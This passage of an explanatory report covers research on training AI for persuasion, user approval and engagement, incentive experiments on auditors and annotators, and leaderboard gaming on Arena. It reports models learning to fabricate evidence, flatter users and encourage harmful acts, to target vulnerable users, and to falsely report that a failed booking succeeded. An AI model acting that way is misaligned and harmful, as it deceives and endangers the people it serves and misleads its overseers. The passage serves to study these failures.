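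The sales result for Llama is much weaker. Misrepresentation increased by only about three pitches in 1,024, and in two of the three runs training did not change the rate. The paper's abstract pairs this 14 per cent relative increase with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain comes from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. The "sales" are also forced choices between two pitches, so no simulated customer could decline to buy.

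El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by details such as age, education and income. The trained models still won more votes, but problems became more common in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 with the original audience. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales pitches increased on average with both audiences. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased with the original audience and fell slightly with the new one.

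The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to real people. In 925 choices between pitches from the trained and untrained models, 38 participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2 per cent of the time. However, El and Zou did not train a control model on randomly chosen winners, so some of the changes may come from training a model on its own writing rather than from competition.

The only remedy they tested was the instruction to be truthful, which did not prevent the increases. OpenAI's fine-tuning service provided one outside safeguard by rejecting their election task, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

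### Persuading a juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, because fabrications are easier to count when a model has a fixed list of facts to work from. A small Qwen model played a prosecutor who could use only the listed evidence. A larger model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The experiment tests the same idea as El and Zou's with a stronger training method, but it isn't a replication.

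The smaller of two prosecutor models argued before a stubborn juror who started at a 10 per cent probability of guilt. It raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards, out of a possible 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they tried to sell a house or gave nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward did not distinguish it from fabrication.

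Some of these fabrications were probably mistakes rather than deliberate deception. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising false claims when the researchers asked about them directly.

Several remedies had little lasting effect. Telling the model which tactics were acceptable reduced misconduct at first, as did fine-tuning on clean examples, but the benefit shrank as training for persuasion continued. Wei and colleagues also taught the models to detect fabrications. The models became almost perfect at detecting them but still used misleading tactics about as often as before.

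A direct penalty worked better. It subtracted 0.3 points of reward for each type of misleading or coercive tactic in a trial, which reduced the number of such tactics by 55 to 57 per cent. The reduction was 60 to 72 per cent for models that had first learned from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. Coercion fell more than distortion. The same larger model served as juror, auditor and source of the penalty, so part of the measured improvement may be due to tactics that it failed to detect.

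The penalty also made the models less persuasive than plain training for persuasion did. For the smaller prosecutor model, the shift in the juror's belief grew by about 27 per cent with the penalty and about 76 per cent without it. A sales team that adopted the penalty would have lower sales figures, while most of the benefit would go to customers.

### Approval from users who can be manipulated

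Many chatbots collect thumbs-up clicks from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when such clicks become the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated conversations from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both, and repeated the cycle.

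Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and the model learned to give it. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that her plan to take medicines from work and sell them was clever. In another setting, a booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. It also learned to agree with extreme political views.

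Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else appropriately. The model could read descriptions of the users, which suggested that the manipulable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up, half the users were manipulable, and the only visible difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue. The model still learned to target the manipulable users, and did so faster than before.

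When the opening messages gave no clue about which users were manipulable, the model had to work this out from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with manipulable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

A company could easily miss this kind of harm. If a model gives bad advice to only 2 per cent of users, the overall rate of bad advice rises by at most two percentage points. The model trained when 2 per cent of users were manipulable scored the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

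Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, but benchmark scores improved, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped reporting false successes and instead began talking users out of making a booking.

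The experiment's main weakness is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made these users reward bad advice, and in one setting harmful actions always turned out well for the user, which they admit is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of users, but not how large that group is among a real chatbot's customers.

### How training amplifies agreement

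Real people's ratings also favour agreement to some extent. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

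*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrowed that finding by examining three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Training on human ratings therefore doesn't always make models flatter users, but it may do so on particular topics or with particular rating instructions.

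Even a local bias can matter, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and suppose that the model agrees with a probability of p before training. To keep the maths simple, assume that all agreeing answers get the same reward, which is higher by d than the reward for all correcting answers. If s is the strength of training, the probability of agreement afterwards is

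p × e^(sd) / (p × e^(sd) + 1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and d = 1, agreement rises from 20 per cent to 40 per cent at a strength of 1 and to 65 per cent at a strength of 2. If corrections earn the extra point instead, agreement falls to 8 per cent at a strength of 1. A model that starts at 1 per cent agreement would reach only 3 per cent at a strength of 1, so a model that is confident of the facts is harder to corrupt.

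Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with the models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers to choose from made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others. This matches the theory, but companies' private reward models may have a different bias, and the test prompts are not a sample of real conversations.

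Their proposed remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which would be exactly one point in the example above. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The remedy also depends on detecting agreement reliably, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

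Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares a mistake in the prompt will reward agreement with it. If they are right, a company that replaces paid raters with its own users' clicks will get more sycophancy, since users nearly always rate answers to their own prompts.

### What users reward

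A company that trains for approval needs to know whether people approve of answers that harm their judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a personal conflict in which most observers thought the narrator was wrong, and then saw a flattering or frank AI answer. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or frank chatbot for eight rounds.

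| Effect of flattery compared with frankness | Written scenario | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. But Cheng and colleagues measured what participants intended to do, not whether they actually used the AI again or apologised. The experiments compared two kinds of AI answer, so they can't show how either would compare with no advice.

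People make similar choices when they can try the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

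People seem to want flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes a study in which ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once the answers became openly sycophantic. A company that optimizes for ratings should therefore end up with moderate flattery, which is harder for users and staff to notice than extreme flattery.

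The results also depend on the metric. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction with a deliberately objective AI at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the standard version. The standard version also scored higher than two sycophantic ones. Yet conversations with the objective AI were about as long as those with the others. A team that chose among these models by satisfaction would reject the objective one, even though message counts would differ little.

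These results give a company a reason to choose the wrong signal even if nobody there wants to mislead users. If a team ran Cheng and colleagues' live experiment as an A/B test and looked only at ratings and willingness to return, the flattering model would win on both. To discover the harm, the team would have to ask users about their conflicts, and some of the harm would fall on the other person in the dispute, who may not be a customer.

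### Engagement in a real product

Optimising a language model too far against a reward model can make its answers worse even by the company's own standards. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The answers' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

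When the researchers generated many answers and kept the best, the large model's score roughly followed d(a − bd), where d is how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's typical output, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b is how quickly errors in the imitation reduce that rate. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared.

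Meta later ran into the same problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained models to make its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. Meta tested eight successive versions in week-long A/B tests, and seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much active users did with them.

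The exception was version 12. On users' conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's answers to those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 to 65 per cent typical of successful versions. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. Real users engaged with the characters about as regularly as before, but those who engaged were 2.9 per cent less active. Meta then decided to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65 per cent, and the next three versions restored the upward trend. The limit is plausible, but it is based on only one failure, and Meta changed other things at the same time, including its instructions to raters.

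Meta's engineers also built models to predict thumbs-up clicks, which favoured flattery. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. They often didn't click on useful clarifying questions, so the models favoured long answers over such questions. Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta kept the click models out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose example answers for fine-tuning.

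Nie and colleagues give a rare public account of a team rejecting a convenient signal, and it suggests that commercial pressure does not always favour flattery. Meta openly wanted more engagement, so its engineers had reason to distrust a reward model that failed to increase it. They would have had less reason to distrust a signal that increased engagement while harming users' judgment. Engagement was the main measure in the A/B tests. Meta also checked safety, but Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether users were better off.

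## Experiments on people who measure and are measured

Economists and psychologists have run experiments on pollution auditors, accountants and managers to test how incentives affect measurement. They have also run a few on annotators, the people who rate AI answers for training. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on the staff of an AI company.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

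The strongest experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely checked. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

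Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual arrangement. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
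- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the usual arrangement, so reports from both groups could be compared with independent readings.

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
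|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59 per cent of the independent readings exceeded it. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reform. These firms had the same skills and equipment under both arrangements, so honest error and the difficulty of measuring pollution cannot explain the difference.

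About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which gave plants a reason to respond to more honest measurement mainly when they were far above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases just above it.

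The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant received all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can take the money without reporting more accurately. Even with checks, an auditor who still needs to attract clients benefits from a reputation for leniency.

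There is some evidence that accuracy pay had a separate effect. Reported pollution at reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump in the comparison group. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so another change at the reformed plants could have contributed. A reform that copied only one part, such as pooled payment for AI evaluators, might achieve much less than the full set of changes.

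### Bias that people can't see

A conflict of interest can also distort the judgment of people who are trying to be honest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases with no clear answer under the accounting rules. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others.

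The gap is modest, but the groups differed only in their imaginary employer. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, volunteers played the buyer and seller of a company, and each had an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's.

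Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers earned their main pay. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the chance of future business from the client. The private estimates did not differ significantly between these schemes, and even advisers on a flat fee gave estimates that favoured their clients. However, the experiment had only 56 advisers, about nine for each combination of role and pay scheme, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment, all advisers received a flat fee and some got to know their clients first. The advisers again favoured their own clients, and getting to know the client made no significant difference.

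These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where new incentives made auditors much more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that a pollution reading comes from an instrument, so an auditor who writes down a lower number knows it is false. Valuing a company takes judgment, and an adviser can bias the estimate without noticing. Timing may also matter, because the Gujarat reform removed the plant's power over the auditor before the audit began, while the advisers in the laboratory were offered money for accuracy after they had taken a side.

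Both kinds of distortion could occur on an AI team. A researcher who reruns a benchmark until the score looks good and reports only the best run knows that the other runs scored lower. A product manager who has worked on a model for months and sincerely thinks it is ready is more like the advisers. Accuracy pay might restrain the researcher but do little for the manager. It would be safer for someone who hadn't worked on the model to decide whether to launch it.

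Disclosing the conflict may not solve the problem. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far their interests have compromised them, and people can't disclose a bias they don't know they have. Disclosure can even increase bias, partly because advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel morally free to act on it, according to research by Cain, Moore and Loewenstein summarised by Decision Science News.

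### Mistaking the metric for the goal

People can also lose sight of a goal even when they have no client to please. In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (*Lost in translation*, 2012) found surrogation among managers, though less of it when their pay depended on several measures of the same goal than when it depended on one. In a later experiment, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, 2013) found that managers who helped select the strategy behind the measures were also less prone to surrogation.

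*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* offers a possible explanation. It found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active when people processed the name of a measure than the name of a strategy. A satisfaction score of 4.4 may be easier to keep in mind than "helpfulness".

An AI company could apply both of Choi and colleagues' findings by rewarding staff on several measures and involving them in deciding what the model is for. But helping to choose a goal is different from building a metric, and an engineer who has spent months on a reward model may be especially reluctant to believe it is wrong.

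Combining several measures also helps less if they share a flaw. If three metrics have equally large, uncorrelated errors, averaging them cuts the error variance by two-thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 13 per cent. Thumbs-up clicks, choices between answers and return visits may well have correlated errors, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery raised both the rated quality of answers and people's willingness to come back.

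Surrogation makes motives harder to establish from a company's internal records. A product lead who has come to think of satisfaction as the goal won't write a memo about sacrificing accuracy to increase it, because they won't think they have sacrificed anything.

### The people who supply training judgments

Annotators have their own incentives, but even in 2025 and 2026, very few experiments have randomly varied annotators' pay, bonuses or time limits and compared the resulting ratings of chatbot answers. Most publications describe an incentive scheme without testing it against another.

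For example, *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) paid people $1.75 per example judged and allowed seven minutes for each, or $15 an hour. Each person could judge at most three examples, so they had little to gain from rushing, but people who do this work for a living have more reason to hurry. Mercor, which supplies annotators, warns in its guide *Incentive structures* that per-task bonuses can encourage rushing and that a cap on paid time discourages people from taking complex tasks, though this is advice rather than an experimental result.

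Time limits raise a similar problem. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked raters of AI-written legal work to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, "even if you feel like more time is necessary", although some evaluations involved documents of more than 100 pages. Raters also had to pick a winner even when two answers seemed equally good. All raters had the same instructions, so the ratings can't show what a longer limit would have changed.

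The effect of haste depends on what annotators do when they hurry. Suppose annotators prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one 80 per cent of the time when they are careful, but are careful on only half their tasks. If they choose at random on the rest, the accurate answer still wins 65 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model learns to prefer accuracy, though from a weaker signal. If they instead save time by always choosing the flattering answer, the accurate answer wins only 40 per cent, and the reward model learns to prefer flattery.

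Companies can try to catch careless work with check questions that have a known answer, and pay a bonus to annotators who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of check on 90 online annotators. Some checks openly told the annotator which answer to choose, while others looked like ordinary comparisons but had a clear winner. Passing the disguised checks was a better sign that someone's other answers were accurate. This result doesn't show how much more careful a bonus makes annotators.

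Liu and colleagues also prove that extra checks help less than standard statistics would suggest, because annotators adjust their effort in response. With more checks, a diligent annotator becomes almost certain to pass and can relax slightly without much risk of losing the bonus. In their model, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks, so going from 25 checks to 100 would reduce the loss by about 58 per cent. If annotators did not adjust their effort, the error in judging them would fall exponentially with the number of checks.

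Their method of finding disguised checks carries a further risk, because it uses an existing reward model to pick comparisons with a clear winner. If that model gives flattering answers much higher scores, annotators who mark those answers down could fail the check and lose their bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the questions, which would help only if the experts don't share the bias.

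When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it selected annotators partly for agreement with its researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it used a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. OpenAI said openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. A cut-off like this removes careless annotators, but also careful ones who disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking instead whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This allows for honest disagreement, though someone who always prefers the longer answer would pass.

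The clearest experimental evidence is about how instructions affect people's judgments. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. A route can be judged by the points collected so far or by how good the decisions along it were. Training people to judge in one of these ways brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect, which was significant in some settings but not others.

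People gave different preference labels even though the rules for scoring points stayed the same throughout. But when participants had to apply their training in a new setting, those trained in one of the methods no longer followed it, possibly because they were tired. Routes in a game are also much simpler than chatbot answers. Still, whoever writes the instructions may be able to change what a reward model learns without changing anyone's pay.

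Using AI raters doesn't remove this problem, because their labels also change with task design. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats choices such as how many items a model labels at once as part of the measuring instrument, and cites earlier findings that wording, order and formatting also affect human annotators. AI raters aren't paid, so such changes in their labels are not evidence of a financial motive.

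### Would AI teams respond in the same way?

Like Gujarat's plants, AI developers often choose who evaluates them and know things an outside evaluator may not, such as how many candidate models they tried and which tests those models failed. The conflict of interest can be stronger inside a company, because the people who build a model may also choose the metric used to decide whether it is good enough.

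Not all of these differences make AI teams safer. AI staff are highly trained and many care about their professional reputation, but the same was true of the auditors in the accounting experiment, who had five years' experience on average. Back-checks are also harder for some qualities than for others. An independent group can rerun a maths benchmark, as the engineering colleges repeated a pollution reading, but a second panel of raters may favour flattering answers as much as the first did.

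An employee who owns 0.001 per cent of a company gains $10,000 if a launch adds $1 billion to its value. Few individual decisions about a metric could make that much difference, so equity is a weaker reason to distort a particular number than a bonus tied to it. But equity also gives everyone on the team a reason to hope for the same result. In the company-valuation experiment, the two sides' estimates averaged $13.7 million, close to the experts' $14 million, because their opposing biases nearly cancelled out. When everyone in a launch meeting owns shares, their equity biases them all in the same direction, so averaging their views doesn't remove the bias.

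Fast feedback should protect AI teams from some mistakes. Meta discovered within a week that version 12 of its character model made users less active, while a false pollution report could go unnoticed for years. But feedback corrects a bad metric only if it measures something the metric missed.

Researchers could run a direct experiment on AI teams without access to a major company. They could hire machine-learning engineers, give them the same small open model and ask each to build the assistant that serves users best. The engineers could train it on simulated thumbs-up clicks, an accuracy check or a mixture, but the researchers would secretly make the clicks favour agreement with false claims. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would earn a bonus when simulated users return, and the other half would earn one for their assistant's accuracy on hidden questions. The researchers would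 mainly measure which signal the engineers relied on, whether they looked for the flaw in the clicks and what they disclosed about it.

If 60 per cent of the engineers paid for retention relied mainly on clicks, compared with 30 per cent of those paid for accuracy, an experiment with 42 people in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 40 and 30 per cent, the experiment would need about 356 people in each group for the same chance, which would be expensive with skilled engineers.

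A company could run a cheaper test on its own staff. It could have a separate group rerun a random fifth of all evaluations, tell only half the teams in advance, and compare how far each team's reported scores exceed the rerun scores. This would isolate the effect of expecting a check, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't do. The experiment with hired engineers would test the choice of reward signal more directly, but a bonus for a week's work is a poor substitute for years of equity and promotions. Finding no effect would therefore be weak evidence that incentives have no effect inside companies, while a large effect from such a small bonus would be hard to dismiss.

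## What leaderboards, papers and release reports reveal

Outsiders can rarely see how an AI company chose a reward signal, but they can see the scores it publishes. Researchers have searched leaderboards, academic papers and release reports for signs that companies put scores ahead of quality. These records are good evidence of what companies did but weaker evidence of why, because a team that wants the best model and a team that wants first place on a leaderboard do many of the same things.

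### Private tests on Arena

The best-studied leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. Ignoring ties, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and a model rated 10 points above should win about 51 per cent.

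*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using data on 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose that the audit began when they noticed that one of Cohere's models was appearing in few contests. When they asked the organisers why, they learned that some companies were testing several versions of a model in private.

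To find these private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. They counted 27 from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. Models sometimes answer this question incorrectly, so the counts are approximate, and Meta may stand out partly because it was preparing a launch. But Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta and many other developers with pre-release testing, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

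Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, although some of the Cohere models were part of Singh and colleagues' audit.

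The two sides disagree about how much luck adds to a rating when a company lists only the best of many variants. In simulations, Singh and colleagues reported a gain of roughly 100 points from testing 10 variants in one part of their paper, but roughly 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

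Arena's figure is about right if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would be rated about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the fewest Arena accepts, it would be rated about 22 points too high. Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena by secretly submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly called the gap ordinary statistical noise, but a company that could keep the higher rating would still have gained four places.

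In a second trial, Singh and colleagues submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. The gap probably reflected both luck and a real difference in what voters liked. Arena sees the real difference as useful because it helps companies find their best models, and it says that fresh votes soon remove the effect of luck. Both claims are reasonable, but if voters favour a chattier or more flattering variant, fresh votes will only confirm its high rating.

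### What happened with Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. In the announcement, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the models, had an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. Users who tried the released Maverick were confused because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. The version on Arena turned out to be a slightly different model that Meta had "optimized for conversationality".

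Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to voters, and Arena tightened its rules. The version that people could download came 32nd when Arena tested it.

Meanwhile a rumour spread that Meta had trained its models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this on April 7 and said that quality was uneven because it takes time to get new models running properly on different services. In that statement, he did not dispute that Meta had sent Arena one model and released another.

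In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta as its chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) also recounts. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. LeCun did not run the Llama 4 team and had fallen out with Meta over its direction, so he isn't a neutral witness. But his account fits the public record and doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial.

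One company chose a special version of its model for Arena, which is the strongest public evidence that a company fitted a model to a metric. Measurement error is a poor explanation, because the people who chose that version knew it wasn't the one they were releasing. It is less clear who made the decision, or whether anyone thought the words "experimental chat version" were enough disclosure.

The affair also shows how quickly outsiders can correct a misleading score when they can test the model themselves. Anyone could download Maverick and compare it with the version on Arena, and outsiders exposed the mismatch within a week. If Meta had offered the model only through its own app and quietly changed it after the test, users would have had much less evidence.

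### Training for a ranking

Companies can also raise their ratings by learning what Arena's users ask. Developers see the prompts from every contest their models enter, and some see far more than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. The 83 open-weight models in their study, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent.

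Arena objected that the researchers had undercounted open models, whose real share it put at 40.9 per cent. But the researchers' two groups add up to 38.6 per cent, so the two sides mostly disagree about what to call open. Arena also shows leading models more often. This is meant to give visitors a better experience, but it can also give the leading companies more data with which to stay ahead. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 per cent of contests, while the peak for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3 per cent.

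Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by training three copies of a small Cohere model, each with a different share of training examples from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
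|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 112%" is the relative increase from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model went from losing about three in four contests against Llama to winning about half.

Arena replied that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result can't show for certain what would happen on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6 per cent correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is reassuring for models in general, but training specifically on Arena data could weaken it. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it is a poor guide to how many rating points the data would add.

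It is also hard to say whether the gain is a distortion. Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the quirks of one test at the expense of general ability. But nobody would expect practice at conversation to improve answers to multiple-choice questions, and Arena's prompts come from real people. The repeated prompts are more suspicious, because 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, and a company that trained on December's prompts would have trained on some of January's too.

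In July 2025 Business Insider reported, citing documents it had seen, that contractors on a Scale AI platform were helping xAI's Grok rise on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two AI-built websites. The aim was to beat Anthropic's Claude. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, defended this as a normal part of model development, in which companies collect data on whatever their models do badly.

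That defence has some merit, because a model that learns to build better websites is more useful to people who want websites, and xAI, unlike Meta, was not reported to have entered a special version. Still, the reported instructions made a leaderboard position an explicit goal of training, which outsiders can usually only suspect. To tell whether users benefited, one would have to test Grok on website requests made outside Arena. The ranking was a useful target if Grok also improved on those requests. Otherwise, the contractors had mostly taught it what Arena's voters like.

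### Arena's new rules and its income

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to make five changes. The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes some of them.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, including private ones | Developers receive the results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model |
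| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Any developer may test several, subject to capacity |
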